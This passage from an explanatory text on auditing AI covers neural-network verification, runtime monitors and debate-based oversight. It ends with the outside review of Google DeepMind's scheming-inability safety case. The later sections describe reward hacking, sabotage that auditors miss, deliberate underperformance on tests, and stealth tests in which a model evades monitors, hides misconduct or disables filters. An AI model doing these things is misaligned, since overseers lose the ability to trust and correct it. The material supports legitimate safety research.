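Here *ρ* is the distance in feet, *θ* the direction of the intruder and *ψ* its heading relative to the aircraft's own, both in radians, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds of the aircraft and the intruder in feet per second. A *ψ* of about 3.14 means that the two are flying in opposite directions. If *y*₀ is the score for "clear of conflict" and *y*₁ to *y*₄ are the scores for the four turns, the claim is that every input in this range gives

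*y*₀ > min(*y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃, *y*₄).

### A proof by hand

The networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. A toy network with one input *x* between 0 and 1 and two such units is enough to show how a proof works:

*a* = max(0, 2*x* − 1), *b* = max(0, 1 − *x*), *y* = *a* + *b*.

Suppose the claim is that *y* never exceeds 1.2. The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input that makes *y* greater than 1.2. Since 1 − *x* is never negative in this range, *b* is always 1 − *x*, and only *a* has two possible states.

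- If *x* is at most 0.5, *a* is zero and *y* = 1 − *x*. For *y* to exceed 1.2, *x* would have to be below −0.2, which is out of range.
- If *x* is at least 0.5, *a* is 2*x* − 1 and *y* = *x*. For *y* to exceed 1.2, *x* would have to be above 1.2, which is also out of range.

No counterexample exists, so the claim is true for all of the infinitely many inputs.

Now suppose the claim is that *y* never exceeds 0.9. A tester who tries the inputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 will find no violation, because the highest result is exactly 0.9. But in the first case *y* = 1 − *x*, which exceeds 0.9 whenever *x* is below 0.1. For example, the input 0.05 gives 0.95, which anyone can confirm by running the network.

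### How Reluplex searched

Splitting every unit into two cases is impractical because each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all networks.

Their program, Reluplex, puts off the splitting. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear equations and inequalities, and at first treats a ReLU's input and output as unrelated. In the toy network, a search for *y* > 0.9 might begin with *x* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.5, which gives *y* = 1. These values satisfy the linear equations, but 2*x* − 1 is zero, so *a* should be zero too. Reluplex corrects *a*, which lowers *y* to 0.5, and then changes *x* to bring *y* back above 0.9. At *x* = 0.05 all the constraints are satisfied, so Reluplex has found a counterexample without splitting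 any unit.

Once Reluplex has corrected the same unit five times, it splits that unit into its two cases. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each unit can take, as in the hand proof for *b*. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about 10% of the units, the narrower ranges determined which case applied to each of the others.

The table shows six of the ten claims they tested. The times are totals for the networks on which Reluplex reached an answer.

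| Claim | Networks tested | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, ahead and approaching | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold when the intruder is distant and slow | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| "Clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
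| "Strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| After "weak left" and with a large vertical separation, only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
| No strong turn when the vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer | – |

The counterexample to the fifth claim showed a real fault, because the network's advice differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address it.

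### What verifiers can handle now

These networks have since become an easy test. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three programs answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions within a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 claims and found counterexamples to 47.

An ACAS Xu network has only about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Verifiers can now handle some networks with millions of parameters, but less reliably. In one set of 200 questions about image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the winning program, α,β-CROWN, answered 80%. Its developers proposed this set and left out questions that a basic method could settle, so the figure understates its success on a set that includes easy questions.

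The number of inputs also limits what verifiers can prove. In another set, the networks had between 500,000 and 68 million parameters but only five inputs that could vary, and the two best programs answered 20 of 21 questions. A network that classifies images has thousands of inputs, and verifiers can usually prove only narrow claims about it. One such classifier, trained specifically to make proofs easier, got 83.5% of the test images right. α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66% of the test images that changing each pixel's colour values by up to 2/255 of their range would not alter the answer.

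Networks based on the transformer, the design behind language models, are even harder to verify. The competition's image-recognition transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, while large language models have billions.

Verifiers can also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample from NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the main ranking, and one from α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers produced it in two months, mostly by having Anthropic's Claude write the code. An auditor can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but has to trust an answer that none exists if it comes without a proof, so it makes sense to seek the same result from two verifiers that share little code. A longer-term goal of the competition is to require programs to output proofs that others can check.

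### Is it the right claim?

Katz and colleagues proved their claim about the approaching intruder for all 42 networks they tested, but the claim covers very little. Both aircraft are flying at more than 950 feet per second and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so at a distance of 1,800 feet they are less than a second apart. An aircraft that began a strong turn immediately would move only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The proof rules out absurd advice at the last moment, but an auditor would also want to know whether the network had advised a turn half a minute earlier.

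A proof can also fail because the claim being tested is wrong, even when the network's behaviour is acceptable. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks to the claim that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score, but the researchers judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may keep advising it even when the intruder is far away.

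None of the ten claims is that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Proving that would require analysing a whole encounter, in which the aircraft responds to the advice, the geometry changes and the system may switch to another of the 45 networks. Katz and colleagues left this for later work. Some newer tools can analyse a network together with the vehicle it controls, but the result also depends on how accurately the equations describe the vehicle.

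### Does the aircraft compute the same numbers?

Mathematical proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Reluplex rounded too, because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. It regularly checked the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer.

The computer on the aircraft may also round numbers differently than the verifier assumed. In the toy network, *y* never exceeds 1 in exact arithmetic, but it reaches 1 at both ends of the range, where a tiny rounding error could push it over. Ladner and colleagues faced such borderline cases in the competition. They fixed the software that checks counterexamples so that everyone would get the same verdict, but they say this cannot show which verdict is right for other implementations.

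An auditor can reduce the problem by asking for a proof with a margin. For ACAS Xu, the developer would prove that the score for "clear of conflict" exceeds the lowest other score by at least *m*, and then show that rounding on the aircraft's computer always changes the difference between two scores by less than *m*.

### How do you specify a pedestrian?

The ACAS Xu claims can be stated formally because distances and speeds have a clear meaning. Nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian or a runway, so nobody can formally state the claim that a network recognises all of them.

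Researchers usually prove robustness instead, meaning that small changes to a particular photograph do not change the network's answer. A person has to label the photograph first, and the proof does not cover a pedestrian in a different coat on another street. A network can also be robust but wrong, giving the same incorrect answer despite small changes to the photograph. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that the real concern is accurate perception and that robustness "is not the topic we really care about". They add that the methods for guaranteeing robustness have not scaled to the object detector of a self-driving car. The 2026 competition included an object detector, but a much reduced one that reads images of 52 by 52 pixels.

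Another approach replaces the camera with a second network that draws what the camera would see. One example in the competition is a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its designers joined it to an image generator that takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings. A verifier can then check claims about positions and headings, which are easy to state. But the proof covers only images that the generator can draw, so the controller could still fail on a wet taxiway at dusk if the generator never draws one.

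### Learning assurance in European aviation

Regulators therefore can't rely on proofs alone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the way a model learns from data. Its non-binding 2024 guidance asks developers to show that the training data represent the operational design domain, and to verify the trained model both before and after converting it for the aircraft's hardware. The second check addresses the rounding problem. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not more autonomous ones. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI. SAE International and EUROCAE, which publish aviation standards in America and Europe, have a joint committee for a standard (ARP6983/ED-324) on developing and certifying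 aviation products that use AI.

Much of this is process evidence, but proofs can contribute. EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace published a report on formal methods for learning assurance in 2023. Collins also supplied the competition with networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. The questions include whether the estimate is stable when some inputs change by 5% to 40%, and whether it moves in the expected direction when inputs shift by 5% to 20%. Seven programs answered all 62 questions, proving 45 claims and finding counterexamples to 17. An auditor could use results like these to decide which operating conditions to exclude or whether to send the network back for retraining.

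### A simple controller behind a complex one

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can currently give strong assurance for an AI component itself. They prefer to put little trust in it and surround it with simpler parts that engineers can check by conventional means. In their example, an AI flies a drone that counts as safe while it stays inside a permitted area, or "geofence". A conventional navigation system tracks the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the AI is about to cross the boundary.

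The calculation behind such a takeover is short. Suppose the drone flies towards the boundary at speed *v*, the backup needs time *t* to take control, and it can then brake at a rate *q*. The drone will travel

*D* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*q*)

before it stops. At 20 metres per second, with half a second to take over and braking at 4 metres per second squared, *D* is 10 + 50 = 60 metres. If the measured position can be wrong by 5 metres, the backup has to take over at a measured distance of 65 metres. The auditor doesn't need to know anything about the AI, just as with the limiter on the insulin pump.

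This arrangement also makes testing more practical. Suppose the AI heads for the boundary once in 1,000 hours, and the backup fails to stop it once in 10,000 attempts. The drone would then leave the area once in ten million hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that rate directly would take 30 million hours of flight without a failure. Testing the two parts separately would take about 3,000 hours of flight in which the AI never heads for the boundary, and 30,000 staged approaches in which the backup stops the drone every time.

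The multiplication is valid only if the backup works as well when the AI fails as it does at other times. Jamming the satellite signal could make both fail at once, so the auditor should include jamming in the staged approaches.

The backup can also cause accidents. It may brake a drone so suddenly that the drone drops into another aircraft's path, or it may take over a safe flight because of a faulty reading. The auditor has to examine the takeover itself as a hazard and count false alarms, since operators may switch off a backup that interrupts too many flights.

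### The monitor's view of the world

The braking calculation is correct only if the drone's position estimate is accurate. If the estimate is off by 30 metres instead of 5, the backup takes over when the drone is actually 35 metres from the boundary, and the drone stops 25 metres outside it.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two kinds of information that a monitor needs. One is how the world works, such as how quickly a vehicle can brake, which engineers can write down and check. The other is what is around the vehicle at the moment. Conventional navigation provides this for a geofence, but a monitor for a self-driving car needs the positions of pedestrians, and recognising them usually takes machine learning. If the monitor uses the same list of objects as the main system, and the list leaves out a pedestrian, the monitor will approve a path straight through that person, even if its check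 on the car's actions is mathematically perfect.

The list can be wrong even when the sensors work. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed a woman walking with a bicycle. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next few seconds the software classified her as a vehicle, as "other", as a bicycle, as unknown and as a bicycle again. Because the classification kept changing, the software never correctly predicted her path. A monitor that relied on the software's predictions would have had no better warning.

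One option is to give the monitor its own, simpler sensing. A radar that detects any solid object ahead can trigger emergency braking without identifying the object. But it may brake hard for a cardboard box, and it does not help against a car coming from the side. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current emergency braking systems had some effect against rear-end collisions and none against sideways collisions at intersections.

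They suggest several monitors for different conditions, such as heavy traffic and open highways, with a separate detector that chooses between them. This should reduce false alarms, but the auditor then has to check the detector as well. A company can also simplify the monitor's task by limiting where the vehicle runs. For example, a driverless shuttle on its own fenced track doesn't have to recognise pedestrians.

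ACAS Xu is somewhere between the drone and the car. A monitor could use a one-line rule to overrule "clear of conflict" whenever an intruder is close and approaching. But if the monitor and the network used the same distance sensor, a faulty reading that placed the intruder far away would cause the same error in both.

### Two AI components that fail together

Developers may instead add a second AI system with different sensors, training data or design, hoping that the two will not make the same mistake. If each misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million cases.

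As with programs written by separate teams, the failures are unlikely to be independent. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 is hard to recognise, perhaps because of fog or an unusual posture. Each system misses 10% of these people and nobody else, so each still misses one pedestrian in 10,000 overall. The share that both miss is

0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. That is ten times better than either system alone, but a thousand times worse than the simple multiplication promised. Different cameras would not help much if both sets of training data lacked the same rare event. Bloomfield and Rushby mention an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a driverless Cruise taxi, and they doubt that any test set would have included such a case.

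They accept that combinations of different systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but object that nobody can feasibly test how much a particular combination helps. They therefore give the second AI system a smaller role. It can catch many dangerous situations early and respond gently, so that the conventional backup rarely has to brake hard, but the claim that the vehicle is safe rests on the backup. This seems the right way to account for diversity in an audit, although the car still needs a backup that is good enough, and finding one remains a problem.

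### Proofs and monitors for language models

Formal verification has covered only small parts of language systems. One set of questions in the 2026 competition uses two small classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. One recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, and the other deals with medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. Researchers wrote many variants of a sentence and drew a box around the resulting numbers. The task is to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The proof does not cover the language model, or any new wording whose numbers fall outside the box.

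Monitors carry over better, because they do not depend on the size of the model. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, describe a monitor for rules about the order of events, such as "do not ship the product until the payment is confirmed". They write such rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always", "until" and "eventually". A language model reads the record and labels the events, for example "shipped" or "paid". A conventional program then applies the rule, which in this case is

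(not *shipped*) until *paid*.

If "shipped" appears before "paid", the program reports a violation and the step where it happened, however many messages separate the two events. Language models that judged whole records by themselves became less accurate as the events moved further apart and as the number of rules grew. When the labelling was separated from the logic, even small models matched or beat the most advanced models working alone.

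The monitor can also estimate the risk that the system is about to break a rule, and then change the system's input or replace its output. In experiments, these interventions significantly reduced violations by AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, while largely preserving their performance.

Such a monitor cannot check every rule. Under the rule "every valid invoice must eventually be paid", an unpaid invoice is never a violation, however old, because somebody might still pay it. An auditor would have to add a deadline before a log could show a violation.

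Like the car's list of objects, the labels can be wrong. Even if the logic is flawless, the monitor will let the product ship if the language model labels a promise to pay as a payment. For payments, the simple remedy is to take the label from the bank's records. No such record exists for a rule like "never give harmful medical advice", so somebody has to judge each answer before the logic can be applied.

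## Experiments in which AI helps people judge answers they cannot check

The person who has to judge an AI's medical advice may not know enough medicine to do it. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to let people judge AI work that they could not judge unaided. Most of these methods use another AI, or another copy of the same one, to point out what the person would miss. Auditors could use them on code, reports and safety documents, where a monitor has no fixed limit to enforce. But the added AI's work also needs checking.

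### How researchers test the help

Experimenters choose questions they know the answers to and recruit judges who don't know the answers. The judges may lack the expertise, or the experimenters may withhold a text that contains the answer. Some judges get help from an AI and others answer unaided, and the experimenters compare how often each group is right. A third group that can read the text shows the most that the AI's help could achieve.

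A common baseline is "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one of two answers while the judge questions it. The experimenters assign the AI the wrong answer half the time, so a judge would be right in 50% of cases by always believing it.

In this design, the correct answers are known only for the questions in the experiment, so an auditor who relies on the results has to assume that the AI's help works as well on questions nobody can answer yet.

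### Written critiques

The simplest kind of help is a written critique, which is useful only if confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI's language models to find flaws in summaries. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, although the story ended by thanking "Minecraft Steve". The critique was that the summary should mention that the story is set in a video game. A reader might overlook this but can confirm it in seconds.

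People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who did not. They also found 50% more of the flaws that writers had deliberately hidden in misleading summaries. These readers had the original text, so they had the ground truth but lacked time and attention.

Saunders and colleagues also compared a model's ability to tell flawed summaries from good ones with its ability to describe the flaws. They found no clear sign that the second ability caught up with the first as models grew, which suggests that even large models detect flaws they don't describe. So when a model's critique lists no serious flaws, an auditor can't conclude that the model detected none.

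*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to code at OpenAI. On code with naturally occurring AI errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". But they sometimes invented bugs, which could lead a programmer to change working code. People working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

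People can do this filtering when the evidence is at hand. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested this on court cases in which a debtor has not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers checked requirements such as the debtor's address and the date of the last payment. On six of seven requirements, they found at least as large a share of the defects with AI help as without it. They sometimes relied on the AI too much but still caught most of its mistakes.

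### A debate about a hike

A judge may be unable to tell when a critic is wrong. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AIs argue for opposite answers, each with an incentive to expose the other's errors. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story's text.

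One debate was about the role a girl called Teena plays in two chapters. In both answers, she goes on a hike with her friend Eddie. In the correct answer, they look for uranium, find no trace of radioactivity and eat lunch. In the wrong answer, Eddie teaches her about isotopes on the way.

Both debaters began with genuine quotations. The first quoted Eddie suggesting that they call it a day, and the second quoted his explanation of how scientists make elements radioactive. In the second round, the first debater replied that this explanation came later, at dinner, and quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. This narrowed the dispute from a character's role in two chapters to when one conversation took place, and gave the judge a verified quotation relevant to the timing. In the last round, the second debater stopped defending the timing and argued that Teena was learning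 throughout the story. The judge chose the correct answer with 85% confidence. If a single consultant had argued for the answer about isotopes, with no opponent, the judge might never have seen the mother's question.

In another failed debate, the two sides disagreed about which of two characters had spoken a line. The line was genuine, but neither debater quoted anything that identified the speaker, and the judge chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence. An auditor could make the same mistake with a genuine test report for a different version of the software.

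### How much debate helps

The table shows how often judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments chose the correct answer.

| Help | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues expected people who could read the story to answer at least 89% of questions correctly. On that assumption, debate closed between 70% and 97% of the gap between those people and human judges who had no help. With AI judges, more persuasive debaters raised accuracy, while more persuasive consultants lowered it. A plausible reason is that in a debate the opponent also becomes more skilful.

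The result depends on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a debater could invent another version of the story and the judge could not tell. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was also access to the text, but an auditor may face a model that reasons better than any person available to judge it.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested that situation at Google DeepMind, using weaker AI models in place of human judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. It clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only on tasks where the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. Results were mixed on mathematics, logic and other tasks without a hidden text. Kenton and colleagues note that consultancy is probably easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer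 half the time.

The newest test with people also used no hidden text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the people started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy left it at about 50%.

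This result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. Guessing would have scored 50%, so more than half of the 16-point rise only brought the judges up to that level. The percentages imply that 92 people judged debates and 80 judged consultancies, and with groups of that size the nine-point difference in their final scores could be due to chance. Accuracy after the debate was somewhat higher when the researchers combined individual judgements by vote, reaching 62.5%, or 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more.

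Results for AI judges varied by model. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. Results may be mixed because the debaters need to know something the judge doesn't. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) cites a finding by Elasky and colleagues that debate without further training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

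Debate may be more useful in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that training with debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model learns to win the judge's approval without doing the task properly. An auditor could count such training as process evidence but would still have to test the finished model.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which AIs work together, rather than as opponents, to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify. The method raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average.

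### Errors that neither side can locate

The debate about the hike narrowed because one debater knew where the other's error was. In a long technical argument, perhaps nobody knows where the error is. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

Suppose an AI defends a reactor design with a calculation of 1,000 steps, each of which has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The probability that every step is right is

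0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007,

so the calculation almost certainly contains an error. The opposing AI may know this and still be unable to say where the error is. If it picks a step at random for the judge to examine, that step will be correct 99.5% of the time. The judge then sees the challenge fail and may accept the design.

Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed "prover-estimator debate" in 2025 to deal with this problem. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true and does not have to find the false one. If the prover disputes a probability, the two repeat the procedure on that smaller claim until they reach something a person can judge. In the reactor example, the estimator would give every step a 99.5% chance of being correct. The prover could not fairly object to any of these estimates, but together they make the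 calculation only 0.7% likely to be free of errors.

The proposal is theoretical, and its guarantee holds only if the argument is stable, meaning that slightly different estimates would not change the conclusion much. The reactor calculation is very unstable. If the estimator gave each step a 99.99% chance of being right instead of 99.5%, the probability that all of them are right would rise from 0.7% to about 90%, and a judge could hardly tell which estimate was better. A developer with a safe design would therefore need a more stable argument, perhaps one with several independent checks on the result. For some true claims, nobody may be able to find a stable argument.

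### When the model is much stronger than the judge

Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight fares as the gap in ability grows. They expressed the gap in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. A player rated *D* points below an opponent wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)),

so at a gap of 400 points the weaker player wins about one game in 11.

Researchers tested oversight in four games, including a debate, a search for malicious code and the party game Mafia, in which players try to identify secret killers. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in strength between the overseer and the overseen system, but success fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger. Auditors therefore can't rely on a good result from an earlier model and need to test each stronger model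 again, with judges like the ones who will oversee it.

### Hazard analysis with an AI assistant

Builders also use AI to draft the documents that auditors read. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) considers hazard analysis for a robot that cares for elderly people at home. An AI that learned from general robotics literature might list mechanical failures and collisions but leave out a user with dementia who doesn't react to a warning signal. An engineer who starts from this list may spend the available time correcting it and never think of the missing hazard.

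Siddique models the effect with illustrative numbers. An engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards, and the AI finds 65%. An engineer who reads the AI's list first considers only 80% of the possible failures, spends 30% of the effort looking for new ones and keeps 70% of the findings that the AI's list lacks. Managers, impressed by the AI's speed, allow only 60% of the usual time. The share of the AI's missed hazards that the engineer finds is then

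0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85 ≈ 0.086,

and the two together find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 ≈ 68% of all hazards. That is fewer than the engineer would have found alone.

| Arrangement | Hazards found in Siddique's model |
|---|---|
| One engineer without AI | 85% |
| AI drafts the list, engineer reviews it | 68% |
| Engineer does the analysis, AI handles formatting and cross-references | 84% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
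| Engineer works first, then asks the AI for gaps | 90% |

Nobody has measured these percentages in real projects, and some of the differences come from the assumptions. The 88% is mostly due to having three engineers, since removing the AI from the formula lowers it by less than 0.2 points. The 90% applies only if the engineer who works first has the usual amount of time. If that time is cut by the same 40%, the model gives 67%, slightly worse than reviewing the AI's draft. The model therefore supports protecting engineers' time at least as strongly as it supports any particular order of work.

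Whether people form their own opinion before seeing the AI's probably matters too, because people judging skin photographs made worse judgments when the AI was wrong if they had seen its opinion first. An auditor cannot tell from the finished document which came first, and a table that engineers thought through may look identical to one they only edited. Siddique suggests asking which arrangement produced each part of the analysis, whether there is evidence that the AI was good enough for that part, and where the listed hazards came from. Dated drafts could show whether the engineers wrote their own list before they saw the AI's.

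### Comprehension audits

Auditors also have reason to ask whether anybody still understands the code inside AI companies. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. In public AI projects, they found that by June 2026 human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per line on code with detectable AI use as they had written on code in early 2024. For other code, the figure was 46%. Reviewers may comment less without paying less attention, and work inside the companies may differ from work on public projects.

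Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which are oral examinations to test whether a team understands its own work. Auditors choose a piece of work, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and study the code, experiments and decision records before they notify the team. They hold the meeting at short notice so that team members cannot cram. For perhaps 90 minutes, the auditors ask what the change does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail. Team members may use AI to find and display files but not to answer.

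At least one person has to understand each important aspect of the work. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since no one in the field knows. The auditors may use AI to prepare, but they have to conduct the meeting and justify their grade from their own understanding.

A team can pass, pass with conditions or fail. If it fails, the company must hold back every release that depends on the work until the team has closed the gap in its understanding. Repeated failures would force the company to withdraw affected releases. Individual employees should face no penalty, because a penalty would give them a reason to hide what they don't know.

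The auditors can examine only a sample of projects. They can calculate how many audits they need with the method used to calculate how many failure-free miles a driverless car must drive. If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. These figures assume that the auditors recognise every team that lacks understanding. If they recognised only 60% of such teams, they would need 29 audits instead of 17.

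No company has tried the method yet. It tests whether people are competent to oversee the work, not whether they would catch an error. A team can understand its design well and still overlook a mistake in the code. A pilot could measure how well teams' grades predict the faults later found in their work.

### Who checks the AI checker?

Bodkin and colleagues insist on human understanding because they do not accept AI review as a substitute until somebody has proved it adequate. If an auditor can't judge one AI's answer and asks another AI to judge it, the auditor needs a reason to trust the second AI, and the same is true of any further AI asked to check the second. This problem already arises in practice, since investigators use AI to read records of AI agents' work that are too long for people to read. AI help also has limits in hard cases. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditors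 Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that auditors with AI help barely beat chance at recognising sabotaged research.

One partial answer is to require evidence that a person can verify without trusting the checker, such as a quotation with enough context to identify its source, an input that makes a program crash, or a counterexample from a program that verifies neural networks. But this works only for faults that the checker reports, so the auditor has nothing to verify when it reports none.

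Auditors can plant errors in documents to learn how much to trust a clean report, as they could with officers who approve military targets. Suppose a checker catches 80% of the planted errors and raises no false alarms. If 10% of real documents contain a serious error and the checker catches those equally well, about 2% of the documents it passes still contain one. The caveats about testing officers also apply here.

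Using several different models can help a little. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate. Accuracy rose from 58% to 64% in panels that mixed different models, but did not improve in panels of copies of one model. In the panels of copies, outnumbered judges gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Judges in the mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so the mix of models may not explain the whole difference.

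People could also check an AI only slightly stronger than themselves, use that AI to check a stronger one, and so on. Each check in this chain can fail. If five checks each work 90% of the time, independently of one another, the whole chain works only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. Smaller steps in strength would make each check more reliable but would require more checks. Auditors can measure a check's reliability only on questions whose answers somebody already knows.

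## The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Nobody has a list of known answers that would settle whether a language model could secretly work against the company that runs it. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm in this way. Six outsiders published a review of the argument in April 2026. They worked almost entirely from public documents, so their review is a good test of how much an auditor can learn from those alone.

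### The argument and its premises

The safety case is part of *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025) by Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind. It deals with "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Phuong and colleagues argue that, whatever Gemini's aims are, it lacks the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or people's decisions. They do not try to prove that it has only the intended aims, which would be much harder.

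The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

Stealth is a model's ability to get around oversight. Situational awareness is its ability to work out and use relevant facts about its own deployment, for example by finding and changing a file that limits which tools it can use.

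Phuong and colleagues argue that severe harm requires stealth by comparing AI with employees. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under comparable oversight would have to be as stealthy as those people. They appeal to expert consensus to argue that severe harm also requires situational awareness. Their claim that Gemini lacks these abilities rests on tests and on the assumption that a model that fails the tests would also fall short in real use.

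The argument holds if the model lacks at least one of the two abilities, which seems to give it a margin for error, but the size of that margin depends on whether the judgements about each ability are independent. If an auditor is 80% confident that the model lacks the stealth and 80% confident that it lacks the awareness, and the judgements are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The chance would be higher if one cause could make both wrong, for instance if the model recognised the tests and deliberately did badly on all of them.

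### The tests and their results

The five stealth tests give the model a devious goal to achieve without raising suspicion. In one, it handles customer support tickets and can resolve more of them by breaking company rules, but an overseer may catch it. In another, it has to cover up traces of misconduct, and in a third, it has to phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring system misses it. Most of the 11 situational awareness tests check whether the model realises that something in its own set-up is limiting it. For example, it may have to switch off a swear-word filter to write an angry email.

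According to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the model failed all 50 attempts on each of eight of the 11 situational awareness tests. Its highest success rate was 42%, on a test that required changing a configuration file to get more tools. On stealth, its success rates were low on three of the five tests. It succeeded about 44% of the time at sabotaging decisions and about 35% of the time on a test called Oversight Pattern, which is similar to human performance. At least some of the stealth evidence therefore did not support the premise that Gemini does worse than people.

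Fifty failures also do not show that success is impossible. By the 3/*n* rule, they are compatible with a success rate of up to 6%. A model that succeeded 1% of the time would still have about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of failing all 50 attempts, and it might get thousands of attempts in real use.

### How the reviewers worked

The review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), took six people about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months. Some of them had never worked on a safety case. Phuong clarified the intended main claim before they started, and Google DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

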